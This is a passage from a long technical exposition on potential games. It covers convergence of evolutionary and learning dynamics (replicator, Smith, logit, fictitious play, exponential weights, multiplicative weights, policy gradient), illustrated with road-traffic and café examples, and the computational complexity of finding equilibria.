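Each person who moves from *i* to *j* contributes *F*ⱼ − *F*ᵢ to this sum, so the sum is the total rate at which switchers gain. Some switchers may lose, as long as the others gain more. Suppose three roads take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and their shares change by −1, +6 and −5 percentage points a day. The sum is 0.1 − 1.2 + 1.5 = 0.4, so this movement satisfies the condition even though the quickest road is losing drivers.

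The proof has five steps.

1. By the chain rule, d*P*/d*t* = Σᵢ (∂*P*/∂*x*ᵢ)*V*ᵢ = Σᵢ *F*ᵢ*V*ᵢ. (Only payoff differences matter here, because the changes in the shares sum to zero.)
2. By positive correlation, *P* therefore rises whenever the shares are moving.
3. *P* is continuous and the shares stay between 0 and 1, so *P* has a maximum. It cannot rise without limit, and along any path it approaches some level *L*.
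4. The path has at least one limit point, a state *y* that it approaches arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. Since *P* is continuous, *P*(*y*) = *L*.
5. Suppose the shares would move if they started at *y*. They would soon reach a state *z* where *P* is above *L*. The original path comes so close to *y* that it would then pass close to *z*, and *P* would exceed *L* there too. But *P* never exceeds *L* on that path, so *y* must be a rest point, where the shares do not move.

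Step 5 relies on paths that start near each other staying close for a while. Sandholm ensures this by assuming that *V* is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its values at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

The potential thus serves as a Lyapunov function and rules out both endless loops and chaos. Both can occur without a potential, and the title page of Sandholm's *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2009) shows an example of chaos under the replicator dynamic, a standard model of imitation.

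Positive correlation also makes every Nash equilibrium a rest point. At an equilibrium everyone has a best choice, so no switcher can gain and the sum cannot be positive. The converse needs a second condition, which Sandholm calls noncomplacency. It requires the shares to move if some people could gain by switching. With both conditions, the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria, and every limit point is an equilibrium.

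Milchtaich obtains a related result without fixing a law of motion. On an improvement curve, small groups switch to better choices in any order, so the path can depend on who moves first. The gains that people make at the moment they switch add up to the rise in the potential. If everyone starts on road A and a third of the drivers gradually move to road B, these gains average 1⅔ minutes across all drivers. The average trip falls by much more, from 30 minutes to 23⅓, because each departure also shortens the trip for those who remain on road A.

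### Four ways to revise

The table compares four well-known dynamics. The formulas give the rate of change of *x*, the share on road A.

| Dynamic | What a driver does when the alarm rings | Rate of change of *x* | Positive correlation | Rests only at Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Looks at a random driver and copies a quicker one with a probability proportional to the time saved | *x*(1 − *x*)(20 − 30*x*) | Yes | No |
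| Best response | Takes the quickest road | 1 − *x* below 2/3, −*x* above | Yes | Yes |
| Smith | Picks a road from the map at random and takes it, if quicker, with a probability proportional to the time saved | (1 − *x*)(20 − 30*x*) below 2/3, *x*(20 − 30*x*) above | Yes | Yes |
| Logit | Usually takes the quicker road, but sometimes the slower one | 1/(1 + e^(−(20 − 30*x*)/η)) − *x* | Approximately | Approximately |

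For the replicator, the sum Σ*V*ᵢ*F*ᵢ is the variance of payoffs across the population, which is positive unless everyone earns the same payoff. Under best response, it is the gap between the best payoff and the average payoff. For Smith's dynamic, it is the sum of the squared gains from every possible switch, each weighted by the share of people who could make it.

The replicator can rest outside equilibrium because nobody can copy a choice that no one is making. If all drivers are on road B, they stay there, just as the four commuters could get stuck on the river road when they imitated one another. More generally, the replicator rests wherever all the choices in use have the same payoff, even if an unused choice has a higher one.

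These false rest points are unstable. If even a few drivers are on road A, their share grows and the population moves towards *x* = 2/3. *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics* gives the general result that no path on which every choice is in use can converge to a non-equilibrium rest point. However, the population can take a long time to move away from such a point. While road A is almost empty, its share of drivers grows exponentially, so each tenfold cut in the starting share adds the same delay.

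Smith introduced his dynamic in 1984 to model drivers in highway networks. His drivers compare two travel times, as the imitators do, but they find the alternative route on a map instead of by watching someone else. This difference removes the false rest points. Imitators who occasionally consult the map also avoid them, so the problem comes from relying on imitation alone.

Best response has the right rest points, but the rate of change jumps from 1/3 to −2/3 as the share on road A passes 2/3. Because of this discontinuity, the proof above does not apply directly, though Sandholm reports that analogous results hold. If everyone starts on road B and each driver's alarm rings once per unit of time on average, the share on road A is 1 − e⁻ᵗ until it reaches 2/3 at *t* = ln 3, or about 1.1, and it stays there.

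However, best response may allow more than one path from the same starting state. In the joint-project game, both choices give the same payoff when two-thirds of people choose the joint project. The population may then stay in that state or move towards either extreme, immediately or after any delay.

### Why logit needs an entropy term

Under logit, an agent chooses option *i* with probability proportional to e^(*F*ᵢ/η), where η > 0 is the noise level. Agents nearly always choose the best option when η is small, and choose almost at random when it is large.

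This noise can move a population away from an equilibrium. At *x* = 2/3 the two roads take equally long, so a revising driver picks each with probability ½. Since more than half of the drivers are on road A, road A's share falls. With η = 5, it settles at about 0.60, where road A takes 22 minutes and road B takes 24. The potential *P* falls too, since it was at its maximum at *x* = 2/3.

The function that does rise is

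*P*(*x*) − η Σᵢ *x*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ.

The added part is η times the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly people are spread across the choices. It is zero if everyone makes the same choice and largest if all choices are equally common. For the two roads, the slope of the whole function is 20 − 30*x* − η ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which is zero exactly where the logit dynamic rests. The same proof, with this function in place of *P*, shows that the population approaches rest points of the logit dynamic, which are close to Nash equilibria when η is small.

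### Sets, points and peaks

The convergence theorem in Sandholm's 2000 paper shows that the limit points of each path form a connected set of rest points. If the rest points are isolated from one another, such a set can contain only one, so the path converges to it. On the two roads, every path under Smith's dynamic therefore converges to *x* = 2/3.

Suppose instead that drivers cross a river by one of two identical bridges and then take one of two identical streets, all of which slow down as traffic grows. In equilibrium, half the drivers use each bridge and half use each street. Many divisions of the drivers among the four routes produce this traffic: each route can carry a quarter of them, two routes with no bridge or street in common can carry half each, or the division can fall in between. These equilibria form a line on which the potential is constant. The theorem guarantees that the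 population approaches the line, but it does not rule out that the population keeps drifting along it, ever more slowly.

Sandholm states that a congestion game has a unique equilibrium if its costs strictly increase with traffic. However, the shares on each route are not always unique, as in the bridges example. Milchtaich's version describes the state by the traffic on each resource, which is unique.

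With positive correlation and noncomplacency, a population returns to an isolated equilibrium after a small disturbance if and only if that equilibrium is a local maximum of the potential. In the joint-project game, the potential is 1 if everyone works alone, ½ if everyone joins, and ⅓, its minimum, at the equilibrium where two-thirds join. If slightly more people join, joining pays better and the rest follow, while if slightly fewer join, everyone ends up working alone.

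Finite games with a potential have no equilibria of this kind, since no single switch from an equilibrium can raise the potential. Suppose 300 people play the joint-project game and 200 of them join. Each of the 100 who work alone would gain about 0.007 by joining, and each of the 200 would gain about 0.003 by leaving. These incentives exist because people do not meet themselves. They vanish in a continuous population, so the unstable division counts as an equilibrium there.

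With more choices, such equilibria can outnumber the stable ones. Sandholm's handbook chapter considers three choices whose payoffs are one, two and three times the share of people making them. Each pure state, in which everyone makes the same choice, is a local maximum of the potential. The other four equilibria, in which two or all three choices have equal payoffs, are unstable. Populations reach one of the pure states from most starting points, but not all.

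### What the equations imply for finite populations

A real population is finite and moves in random jumps, so the mean dynamic is an approximation. Its main justification is a theorem Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970. For any fixed length of time and any margin of error, the probability that the population's shares stay within that margin of the mean dynamic for the whole period approaches 1 as the population grows. Each switch moves the shares by only 1/*N*, and many people switch before the state has changed much, so the randomness in their decisions averages out.

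*Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* also requires that, in models with discrete time steps, each agent have only a small chance of revising in any one step. The 300 ice-cream sellers overshot because their chance of revising in each step was too large.

Near a rest point, random fluctuations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the population. In the two-road example with logit noise η = 5, a standard approximation gives a typical deviation in road A's share of drivers of about 1.8 percentage points for 300 drivers and 0.18 for 30,000.

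The theorem covers only fixed periods of time. Under logit, every driver who revises has some chance of taking either road, so over unlimited time a finite population visits every possible state infinitely often, however unlikely, including the one with all drivers on road B.

Two finite populations can even follow the same mean dynamic and have different long-run behaviour. Suppose drivers reconsider at a rate proportional to their own travel time, then copy a random driver regardless of how long that driver's trip took. Sandholm shows in his chapter that this kind of imitation also leads to the replicator dynamic, so a large population will spend a long time near *x* = 2/3. But sooner or later, chance will put everyone on the same road, and they will stay there for ever. Drivers who copy only those with quicker trips never all end up on one road if they start near *x* = 2/3, because nobody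 moves to the slower road.

The potential still restricts what can happen in the long run. When one of *N* agents switches from *i* to *j*, *P* changes by about (*F*ⱼ − *F*ᵢ)/*N*. If payoffs are smooth, the expected rate of change of *P* is Σ*V*ᵢ*F*ᵢ, with an error of order 1/*N*. Since *P* is bounded, its average rate of change over an endless run is zero, so the long-run average of Σ*V*ᵢ*F*ᵢ is at most of order 1/*N*. Under positive correlation, this sum is positive except at rest points, so a larger population must spend a larger share of its time near them. The drivers stuck on one road fit this result, because that state is a rest point of the replicator.

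This argument does not determine which rest point the population will favour. For logit, Sandholm cites a result by Lawrence Blume on people who meet at random to play a finite game with a potential. As the noise becomes small, they spend almost all their time in the long run at the state with the highest potential. In the joint-project game, everyone works alone in that state.

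## Rules that learn from past play

The revision rules so far compare payoffs in the current state. A commuter who chooses by average trip times over the past month may leave a road because it was slow last week, even though it is quick today. That switch can lower both the commuter's payoff and the potential, so the proof that a sequence of better replies must end does not apply. For rules with a memory, the usual approach is to show that beliefs or probabilities move in small enough steps for the potential to rise over the long run.

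### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950. Each agent counts the others' past choices, assumes that they will choose in the same proportions next time, and best-responds to that belief.

Suppose Ann and Bob each go to café A or café B every day. If they meet, each gets a payoff of 3 at A or 2 at B. Otherwise they get nothing. They start at different cafés.

| Day | Bob's past visits to A and B | Ann's past visits to A and B | Ann goes to | Bob goes to |
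|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | A | B |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | B | A |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | A | A |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | A | A |

On day 2 each goes where the other was the day before, and they miss each other again. On day 3 each expects the other at either café with probability ½, so the expected payoff is 1.5 at A and 1 at B. They meet at A, which raises the probability each assigns to finding the other there, and they keep meeting there.

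Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* that beliefs approach the set of Nash equilibria in every finite game where all players get the same payoff. The same holds for any finite game whose best responses to every mixed belief match those of such a game. This includes finite games with a weighted potential, because replacing each player's payoff with the potential leaves the best responses unchanged.

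Let *p*(*t*) be the share of rounds up to *t* in which each agent made each choice, and let *P*(*p*) be the expected potential if the agents choose independently with probabilities *p*. Let *g*(*t*) be the sum, over all agents, of the rise in *P* if that agent alone switched from its past shares to a best response. *g*(*t*) is zero exactly when *p*(*t*) is a Nash equilibrium.

1. In round *t* + 1, each agent's shares move a fraction 1/(*t* + 1) of the way towards its latest best response. If only one agent's shares moved, *P* would rise by that fraction of the agent's gain. Because all of them move together, *P* may rise by less, but the shortfall is at most *C*/(*t* + 1)² for some constant *C*. So *P* changes by at least *g*(*t*)/(*t* + 1) − *C*/(*t* + 1)².
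2. The shortfalls have a finite sum and *P* has a maximum, so the sum of *g*(*t*)/(*t* + 1) over all rounds is also finite.
3. The sum of 1/(*t* + 1) is infinite, so *g* cannot stay above any positive number ε for ever.
4. The shares move by at most an amount of order 1/*t* per round, so *g* needs a number of rounds proportional to *t* to climb from ε to 2ε. Every such climb adds at least some fixed amount to the finite sum in step 2, so there can be only finitely many. Hence *g* approaches zero.

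The potential can fall along the way. Suppose both cafés are worth 1, and Ann and Bob switch whenever their counts are tied. They start at different cafés and swap every day. After two days each has been to each café once, and the expected potential is ½. After the third day, one has been to A twice and the other once, and the potential has fallen by 1/18 to 4/9. The same swap on day 101 lowers it by only about 0.00005.

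### Beliefs can settle while choices do not

Ann and Bob's beliefs in that last example converge to the mixed equilibrium, where each goes to either café with probability ½. Yet they never meet, so each gets zero despite expecting an average payoff of ½. This can happen without ties. If Ann starts by counting half a visit to B for Bob, and Bob starts by counting half a visit to A for Ann, no tie ever occurs and they still miss each other every day.

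Monderer, Samet and Sela call a process "belief affirming" if agents' average payoffs approach what their beliefs lead them to expect. They show that a process can have converging beliefs without being belief affirming. When a two-agent process is belief affirming and its beliefs converge, average payoffs converge to equilibrium payoffs.

Ann and Bob can miss each other forever only because the cafés are equally good. Suppose instead that the payoff is 3 for meeting at A and 2 for meeting at B. If they never met, exactly one of them would be at A in each round, so the share of rounds Ann goes to A and the share Bob does would add up to 1. Monderer and Shapley's theorem requires these shares to approach an equilibrium, but they add up to 2 or 0 in the pure equilibria and to 4/5 in the mixed one, where each person goes to A with probability 2/5. Ann and Bob must therefore meet at some point,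 and from then on they keep going to the same café.

According to *Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, continuous-time fictitious play, in which beliefs change continuously instead of in rounds, reaches a pure equilibrium in almost every potential game from almost every starting point.

### Ordinal potentials and the order of updating

Monderer and Shapley's proof doesn't extend to ordinal potentials. An ordinal potential determines which of two choices is better against any particular choice by the others, but a belief gives weight to several possible choices by the others, so the better choice also depends on the sizes of the gains.

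Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, found a simple way to avoid the difficulty for two agents. In Brown's version the agents take turns, so Bob counts Ann's latest choice before making his own. Suppose Ann switches from *i* to *k* after Bob plays *j*. Only the addition of *j* has changed her belief, so *k* must be at least as good as *i* against *j*. If Bob then switches from *j* to *l*, the same reasoning shows that *l* is at least as good as *j* against *k*. If the game has no ties, each switch is a better reply, so alternating fictitious play follows an improvement path. If the game also has an ordinal potential, that path must end, and the agents' actual choices settle at a pure equilibrium. In the café game, Bob would follow Ann to A on the first day.

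If Ann and Bob update at once, each one's new choice is better against the other's old one, but the new pair need not lie on an improvement path from the old pair, as with the two friends who swap cafés. Berger's *Learning in Games with Strategic Complementarities Revisited* shows that a simultaneous switch does amount to two successive better replies if it keeps recurring and beliefs move a substantial distance before each new switch. Ann and Bob don't meet the second condition, because they switch again after one day and the distance their beliefs move in a day shrinks towards zero.

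*Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property* (Berger, 2004) proves that beliefs converge under continuous-time fictitious play in two-agent games with an ordinal potential and no ties. Berger (2005) conjectured, but did not prove, that choices generally settle when agents update simultaneously in rounds.

### What inertia adds

Fictitious play is demanding in a large group, since a commuter would have to track every other driver's habits and average over all combinations of them. Joint strategy fictitious play needs only one number per road, the average payoff the road would have given the commuter on past days, with everyone else driving as they did. If *V*ᵢ(*a*, *t*) is this average for choice *a*, the next day's traffic changes it to

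*V*ᵢ(*a*, *t* + 1) = *V*ᵢ(*a*, *t*) + [*u*ᵢ(*a*, *x*₋ᵢ(*t* + 1)) − *V*ᵢ(*a*, *t*)]/(*t* + 1).

The agent then picks the choice with the highest average. With two agents, this is ordinary fictitious play, so Ann and Bob could still miss each other forever.

Inertia prevents that. An agent keeps its current choice if that choice has the highest average or ties for it. Otherwise, it switches only with some probability. This random waiting plays the same role as the commuters' coin tosses. Suppose Ann moves to café B on day 2 while Bob, by chance, stays there. They meet, and from then on neither has a reason to leave. Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma proved in 2009 that, with inertia, actual choices almost surely settle at a pure equilibrium in any finite game that has a generalised ordinal potential and in which no agent is indifferent between two choices.

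### Exponential weights

Under fictitious play, an agent switches choices as soon as the averages cross, while exponential weights make the change gradual. Agent *i* keeps a score *y*ᵢ(*a*) for each choice and uses the logit rule to pick *a* with probability *x*ᵢ(*a*) proportional to e^(*y*ᵢ(*a*)). After round *n*, the agent adds γₙ times its estimate of each choice's payoff to that choice's score, where γₙ is the step size. If one road's score is 2 points higher than another's, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to pick it.

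The rule is popular because it limits regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by sticking with the single best choice throughout. With suitable step sizes, average regret approaches zero whatever the others do. Low regret doesn't guarantee that play converges to an equilibrium, even if everyone uses the rule, so convergence has to come from the game's structure.

Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos proved in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (2017) that the probabilities *x*ᵢ themselves, not only their long-run averages, converge almost surely to a Nash equilibrium in generic games with an exact potential. "Generic" means that small changes in payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. The steps must shrink like 1/*n*^β, with β at most 1. Agents may have noisy estimates of the payoffs, including those of choices they didn't make, provided the errors average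 zero and very large errors are rare enough. The rarer very large errors are, the more slowly the steps may shrink.

The proof compares the learning process with the replicator dynamic, along which the potential rises. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out and the probabilities follow that dynamic more closely, so they approach its rest points. A generic game has finitely many rest points, and the probabilities converge to one of them. This cannot be a rest point where an agent gives a better choice zero probability, because that choice's score would keep rising relative to the others and its probability could not stay near zero.

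Drivers often know only how long their own trip took. Cohen and colleagues let such an agent estimate payoffs by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of the choice it made, and recording zero for every other choice. For example, a driver who takes the ring road on one day in ten, for a payoff of −25, records −250 for that road on those days and 0 on the rest. These estimates average to the true payoff of −25, but they vary more as a choice becomes rarer.

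One remedy is to spend a fixed fraction ε of the time choosing at random. The probabilities then converge to a near-equilibrium, and a smaller ε brings it closer to an exact one. Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which ε shrinks over time at a rate matched to the step size, and the probabilities converge to an exact equilibrium.

An earlier paper by Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2016), *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging*, showed that exponential weights converge locally to strict equilibria, where every agent would lose by switching, in generic games with or without a potential. A potential extends this convergence to starting points far from an equilibrium.

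### Follow the regularised leader

Exponential weights belong to a family of rules called follow the regularised leader. If *U*(*t*) lists the total past payoff of each choice, the agent's next probabilities are the *x* that maximises

⟨*x*, *U*(*t*)⟩ − *R*(*x*)/η.

The first term is the total that *x* would have earned, and *R* is a penalty for concentrating on few choices. If *R* is negative entropy, the rule is exponential weights. As the learning rate η grows, the penalty matters less and the rule approaches fictitious play.

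*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proved that the potential never falls under any rule in this family if η is small enough. When an agent's probabilities move a distance *d*, its expected payoff against the others' latest behaviour rises by at least *d*²/η. The others move at the same time, which can lower the potential by up to *Ld*²/2, where *L* measures how sharply the potential curves and *d* is now the combined distance moved by all agents. If η is at most 1/*L*, the net rise is at least *d*²/(2η). If agents update one at a time, the potential never falls, whatever the value of η.

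Under these rules, the potential can stop rising when play is not at an equilibrium. Suppose one road leads by 1,000 points in a driver's totals, and the other road then becomes better by 1 point a day. Under some penalties, the driver takes the first road with certainty until the lead has nearly gone. The driver's behaviour and the potential stay constant for hundreds of days, although the driver could gain by switching roads on any of those days. The proof therefore shows only that play approaches a set of states with equal potential. Such delays also make these rules very slow in some games.

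### When the steps are too large

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) shows that a large constant learning rate can keep exponential weights from converging even in a very simple congestion game. Two drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's cost is half the number of cars on the chosen road. If both take road 1 with the same probability *x* and the learning rate is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, each round multiplies each driver's odds of taking road 1 by e^(5 − 10*x*).

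From *x* = 0.4, the next values are about 0.64, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.19. Road 1 is the better choice when *x* is below ½, but both drivers respond so strongly that they crowd it. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that from almost every shared starting probability, *x* settles into alternating permanently between two values, about 0.145 and 0.855.

Unequal roads can produce chaos. Suppose the delay on road 1 is a quarter of the number of cars on it, the delay on road 2 is 1.4 times as long for the same traffic, and the learning rate is 1 − e⁻⁴⁰. After three rounds, a pair of drivers who started at *x* = 0.4 are at about 0.24, and a pair who started at 0.5 are at about 0.997. Since the first pair moved down and the second moved up, continuity implies that some starting point between 0.4 and 0.5 leads back to itself after exactly three rounds. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, there are then cycles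 of every length, and uncountably many starting points that never settle into any cycle. The paths from any two of these points come arbitrarily close together and separate again, infinitely often.

The linear version of the rule removes the problem with a slight change to the formula. It multiplies each choice's probability by 1 − ε × cost, instead of (1 − ε)^cost, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the first example, with the same learning rate, both drivers move from 0.4 almost exactly to the mixed equilibrium at ½ in one round. If their starting probabilities differ, they end up on different roads.

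Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the linear version raises the expected potential every round in every congestion game, unless the probabilities have stopped changing. Drivers may use different constant rates ε, provided 1 − ε × cost is always positive. The proof uses an inequality by Baum and Eagon about polynomials with no negative coefficients. If we multiply each probability by the polynomial's derivative with respect to it and rescale, the polynomial's value rises unless the probabilities stay the same. Adding suitable constant terms to the expected potential gives such a polynomial. Its derivatives are 1/ε − cost, so this step is the linear update. If the rest points are isolated and every choice starts with a positive probability, play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

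Large populations can overshoot too. Take two identical roads, with a share *x* of drivers on the first, and let drivers copy those with quicker trips, as in the replicator dynamic. If many of them revise between one observation of the traffic and the next, the share jumps from *x* to

*x* + *c* *x*(1 − *x*)(½ − *x*),

where *c* grows with the length of the time step and with the drivers' sensitivity to time saved. Near ½, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − *c*/4. The equilibrium therefore attracts nearby states when *c* is below 8 and repels them when *c* is above 8. At *c* = 16, the largest value for which the shares always stay between 0 and 1, we can write *x* = ½(1 + cos θ), and each step simply triples θ. A tiny error in the starting angle also triples every time, so it soon becomes impossible to predict the traffic.

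Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, study games in which people meet in random pairs, choose between two actions, and do better if they choose differently from their partner. Every such game has a potential. For each game, Bielawski and colleagues construct revision rules that become chaotic when the time step is long enough. Some of these rules involve copying, while others let people consider both actions directly. When the two actions are nearly equally attractive, every imitation rule of the kind they study can become chaotic. The same populations settle in continuous time.

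### When choices change the situation

In a Markov game, agents' choices affect the situation they will face later as well as their payoffs now. Drivers who use a bridge heavily this year may face repairs next year. Each agent has a policy π*ᵢ*, which gives the probability of each choice in every situation. Let *V*ᵢˢ(π) be agent *i*'s expected total payoff from situation *s* onwards, with later payoffs discounted. The game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φˢ for each situation such that

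*V*ᵢˢ(π*ᵢ*′, π₋*ᵢ*) − *V*ᵢˢ(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) = Φˢ(π*ᵢ*′, π₋*ᵢ*) − Φˢ(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*)

whenever one agent changes its policy. This is the exact-potential condition, applied to whole policies and long-run payoffs.

A game can lack a potential even when the payoffs in each of its situations have one. Suppose Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin and receive nothing yet. If the sides match, they move to a room where Ann receives 1 from Bob. If not, they move to a room where Bob receives 1 from Ann. Neither player's choice affects the immediate payoffs in any of the three situations, so a constant is an exact potential for each. But the game as a whole is matching pennies, which has no potential of any kind.

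Learning is harder here because each agent's decision problem depends on the others' policies. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that an agent who treats the others as part of its environment faces a fixed decision problem only while they are not learning. With a Markov potential, the agents' separate adjustments are directed at improving the same function.

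Stefanos Leonardos, Will Overman, Ioannis Panageas and Georgios Piliouras used this in 2021 to analyse independent policy gradient, in which each agent repeatedly moves its policy a step in the direction that raises its own long-run payoff fastest. They proved that if all agents do this at once, they reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, provided that the steps are small and the starting situations are varied enough. Small steps raise Φ for the same reason as before, and a policy that no small change can improve is a best response to the others' policies. A version that estimates the gradients from sampled play also works if agents keep exploring. In 2022, Roy Fox and colleagues proved that independent natural policy gradient converges too. This method reduces to exponential weights when there is only one situation.

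The table lists what each convergence proof requires and what it shows to settle.

| Rule | Conditions | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, everyone updating at once | Finite game with a weighted potential | Beliefs approach the set of Nash equilibria; choices may keep changing |
| Fictitious play, alternating | Two agents, ordinal potential, no ties | Choices settle at a pure equilibrium |
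| Fictitious play, continuous time | Two agents, ordinal potential, no ties | Beliefs approach the set of Nash equilibria |
| Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia | Generalised ordinal potential, no indifference | Choices almost surely settle at a pure equilibrium |
| Exponential weights, noisy estimates for all choices | Generic game with an exact potential, shrinking steps | Probabilities almost surely converge to a Nash equilibrium |
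| Exponential weights, own payoffs only | As above, plus random exploration | Probabilities almost surely converge to a near-equilibrium, or an exact one if exploration fades at a suitable rate |
| Linear multiplicative weights | Congestion game, constant rates with positive factors, isolated rest points, every choice in use at the start | Probabilities converge to a Nash equilibrium |
| Follow the regularised leader | Exact potential, learning rate at most 1/*L* | Play approaches a set with equal potential, and may pause away from equilibrium |
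| Independent policy gradient | Markov potential, small steps, varied starting situations | Policies reach an approximate Nash equilibrium |

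## How long convergence can take

A potential guarantees that agents who improve one at a time will eventually stop switching, but this is of little practical use if it takes longer than the time they have. In threshold networks, the number of switches is at most a small multiple of the number of links, but in other games with a potential it can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1 and all get the same payoff. The payoff is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the states 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110, respectively, and 0 in the other three states. From 000, only the third agent can gain, by moving to 001. From there, only the second agent can gain, and the agents continue this way through all five states.

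Mathematicians call such a path a snake. Two of its states are one switch apart only if they are consecutive, so no single switch can skip part of the path. Anagnostides and colleagues use the fact that for *n* agents with two choices each, some snake passes through at least a fixed fraction of all 2ⁿ states. The revision rule doesn't affect the path, because there is never more than one better reply.

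### When links carry weights

Writing down the payoffs of a snake game can itself take exponentially long, but games with short descriptions can also settle slowly. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) discusses an example in which people choose between two parties. Each linked pair has a weight, positive for friends and negative for enemies, and everyone wants to be with their friends and away from their enemies. The total weight of the pairs who share a party, minus the total weight of the pairs who don't, rises with every better reply.

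If every weight is 1 or −1 and there are *L* links, this total lies between −*L* and *L*. Each switch raises it by at least 2, so there are at most *L* switches. With larger whole-number weights, the same argument gives only a limit equal to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight written with 30 binary digits can exceed a billion, so the limit can be very large even for a game with a short description.

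### Finding a local optimum

PLS, short for polynomial local search, is a class of problems in which the task is to find a local optimum, meaning a candidate solution with no better neighbour. A local optimum need not be the best candidate overall. Each problem has a set of candidates, a score for each one, and a quick procedure that either finds a better neighbour of a given candidate or reports that there is none.

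Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is a local search problem in the class PLS. The candidates are the states, two states are neighbours if they differ in one player's choice, and the score is Rosenthal's potential. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in PLS. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

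Fabrikant and colleagues classified four kinds of congestion game.

| What agents choose | Do all agents have the same options? | Finding a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed sets of resources | No | PLS-complete |
| Any listed sets of resources | Yes | PLS-complete |
| Routes through a network | No | PLS-complete |
| Routes through a network | Yes | Polynomial time |

The proof for the first row starts from a PLS-complete puzzle. People divide between two rooms. Certain trios each have a weight, and the three members of a trio should not all be in the same room. A solution is a division in which nobody can reduce the total weight of undivided trios by changing rooms.

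Fabrikant and colleagues represent each trio by two resources, one for each room. Each user of a resource has a cost of zero if there are one or two users, and a cost equal to the trio's weight if there are three. Anyone who enters a room uses that room's resource for every trio they belong to. Each person's total cost is then the total weight of their undivided trios, so the equilibria of the game are the solutions of the puzzle.

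In some classes of games where finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete, there are games with starting states from which every sequence of better replies takes exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. Even a planner who knew the whole game and chose every switch could not get the agents to an equilibrium quickly using only better replies.

That result does not apply to rules that allow other moves, such as simultaneous revision or learning from past play, but PLS-completeness still limits them. If each step of such a rule were easy to compute and the rule always reached a pure equilibrium in polynomially many steps, a computer could solve every problem in PLS in polynomial time by simulating the agents.

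The efficient method in the last row of the table applies when everyone travels between the same two places. It replaces each road with *n* one-car lanes, and gives them the road's travel times with one car, two cars and so on up to *n*. Sending *n* cars through these lanes with the smallest total lane time minimises Rosenthal's sum, and a standard flow algorithm finds how to do this. But a planner does this calculation centrally, so its speed doesn't limit how long drivers take to converge when they switch routes for themselves.

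### When exact convergence is quick

Drivers who each choose a single road from a list settle quickly, whatever the travel times. With *n* drivers and *m* roads, there are at most *nm* different travel times, which we can rank from shortest to longest. If we compute Rosenthal's sum from the ranks instead of the times, every switch that shortens a driver's trip lowers the sum by at least 1. The sum has *n* terms of at most *nm* each, so there are at most *n*²*m* switches. For 1,000 drivers and three roads, that is 3 million switches, while the number of states has 478 digits.

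This argument fails for routes made up of several roads, because a trip can get shorter while the sum of its ranks rises. It still works in matroid congestion games, where an agent can reach any best response by exchanging one resource at a time, with no exchange leaving it worse off. One example is a game in which each agent chooses any *k* resources from a list. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) gives a limit of *n*²*mk* best responses when each agent uses *k* of the *m* resources. According to *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion* (2008), Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that the matroid property is the most general condition on agents' options that guarantees polynomial convergence.

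A stricter type of equilibrium can take longer to reach. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that better replies can take exponentially many steps to reach a pure perfect equilibrium, one that withstands small mistakes by the agents. In symmetric matroid congestion games, however, best responses can reach one in polynomial time.

### Mixed equilibria

Finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is also hard, even though every pure equilibrium counts as one and there may be others. The problem belongs both to PLS and to PPAD, a class that includes finding fixed points of continuous functions and Nash equilibria of general games. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that it is as hard as any problem that belongs to both classes.

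Their proof turns the search for a resting point of gradient descent into a game. One team of agents chooses a point *x* in a square, another team chooses a point *y*, and everyone receives

−‖*x* − *y*‖² + εφ(*x*),

where φ is a smooth function and ε is small. The teams want to stay together, but they gain a little by drifting uphill on φ, so they can rest only where no uphill direction remains.

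Different agents choose the binary digits of each coordinate, to keep each agent's list of choices short. The small step from 0111 to 1000 would then require four agents to switch together, so Babichenko and Rubinstein add an agent who can override the last digits and make the step alone.

The hardness result applies to computing equilibria to within an exponentially small error. If a larger error ε is allowed, gradient descent reaches an approximate resting point in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, because the potential is bounded.

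### Learning rules with long memories

Learning rules can converge slowly even in games where better replies converge quickly. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) studies fictitious play in a game where both agents receive the same payoff.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
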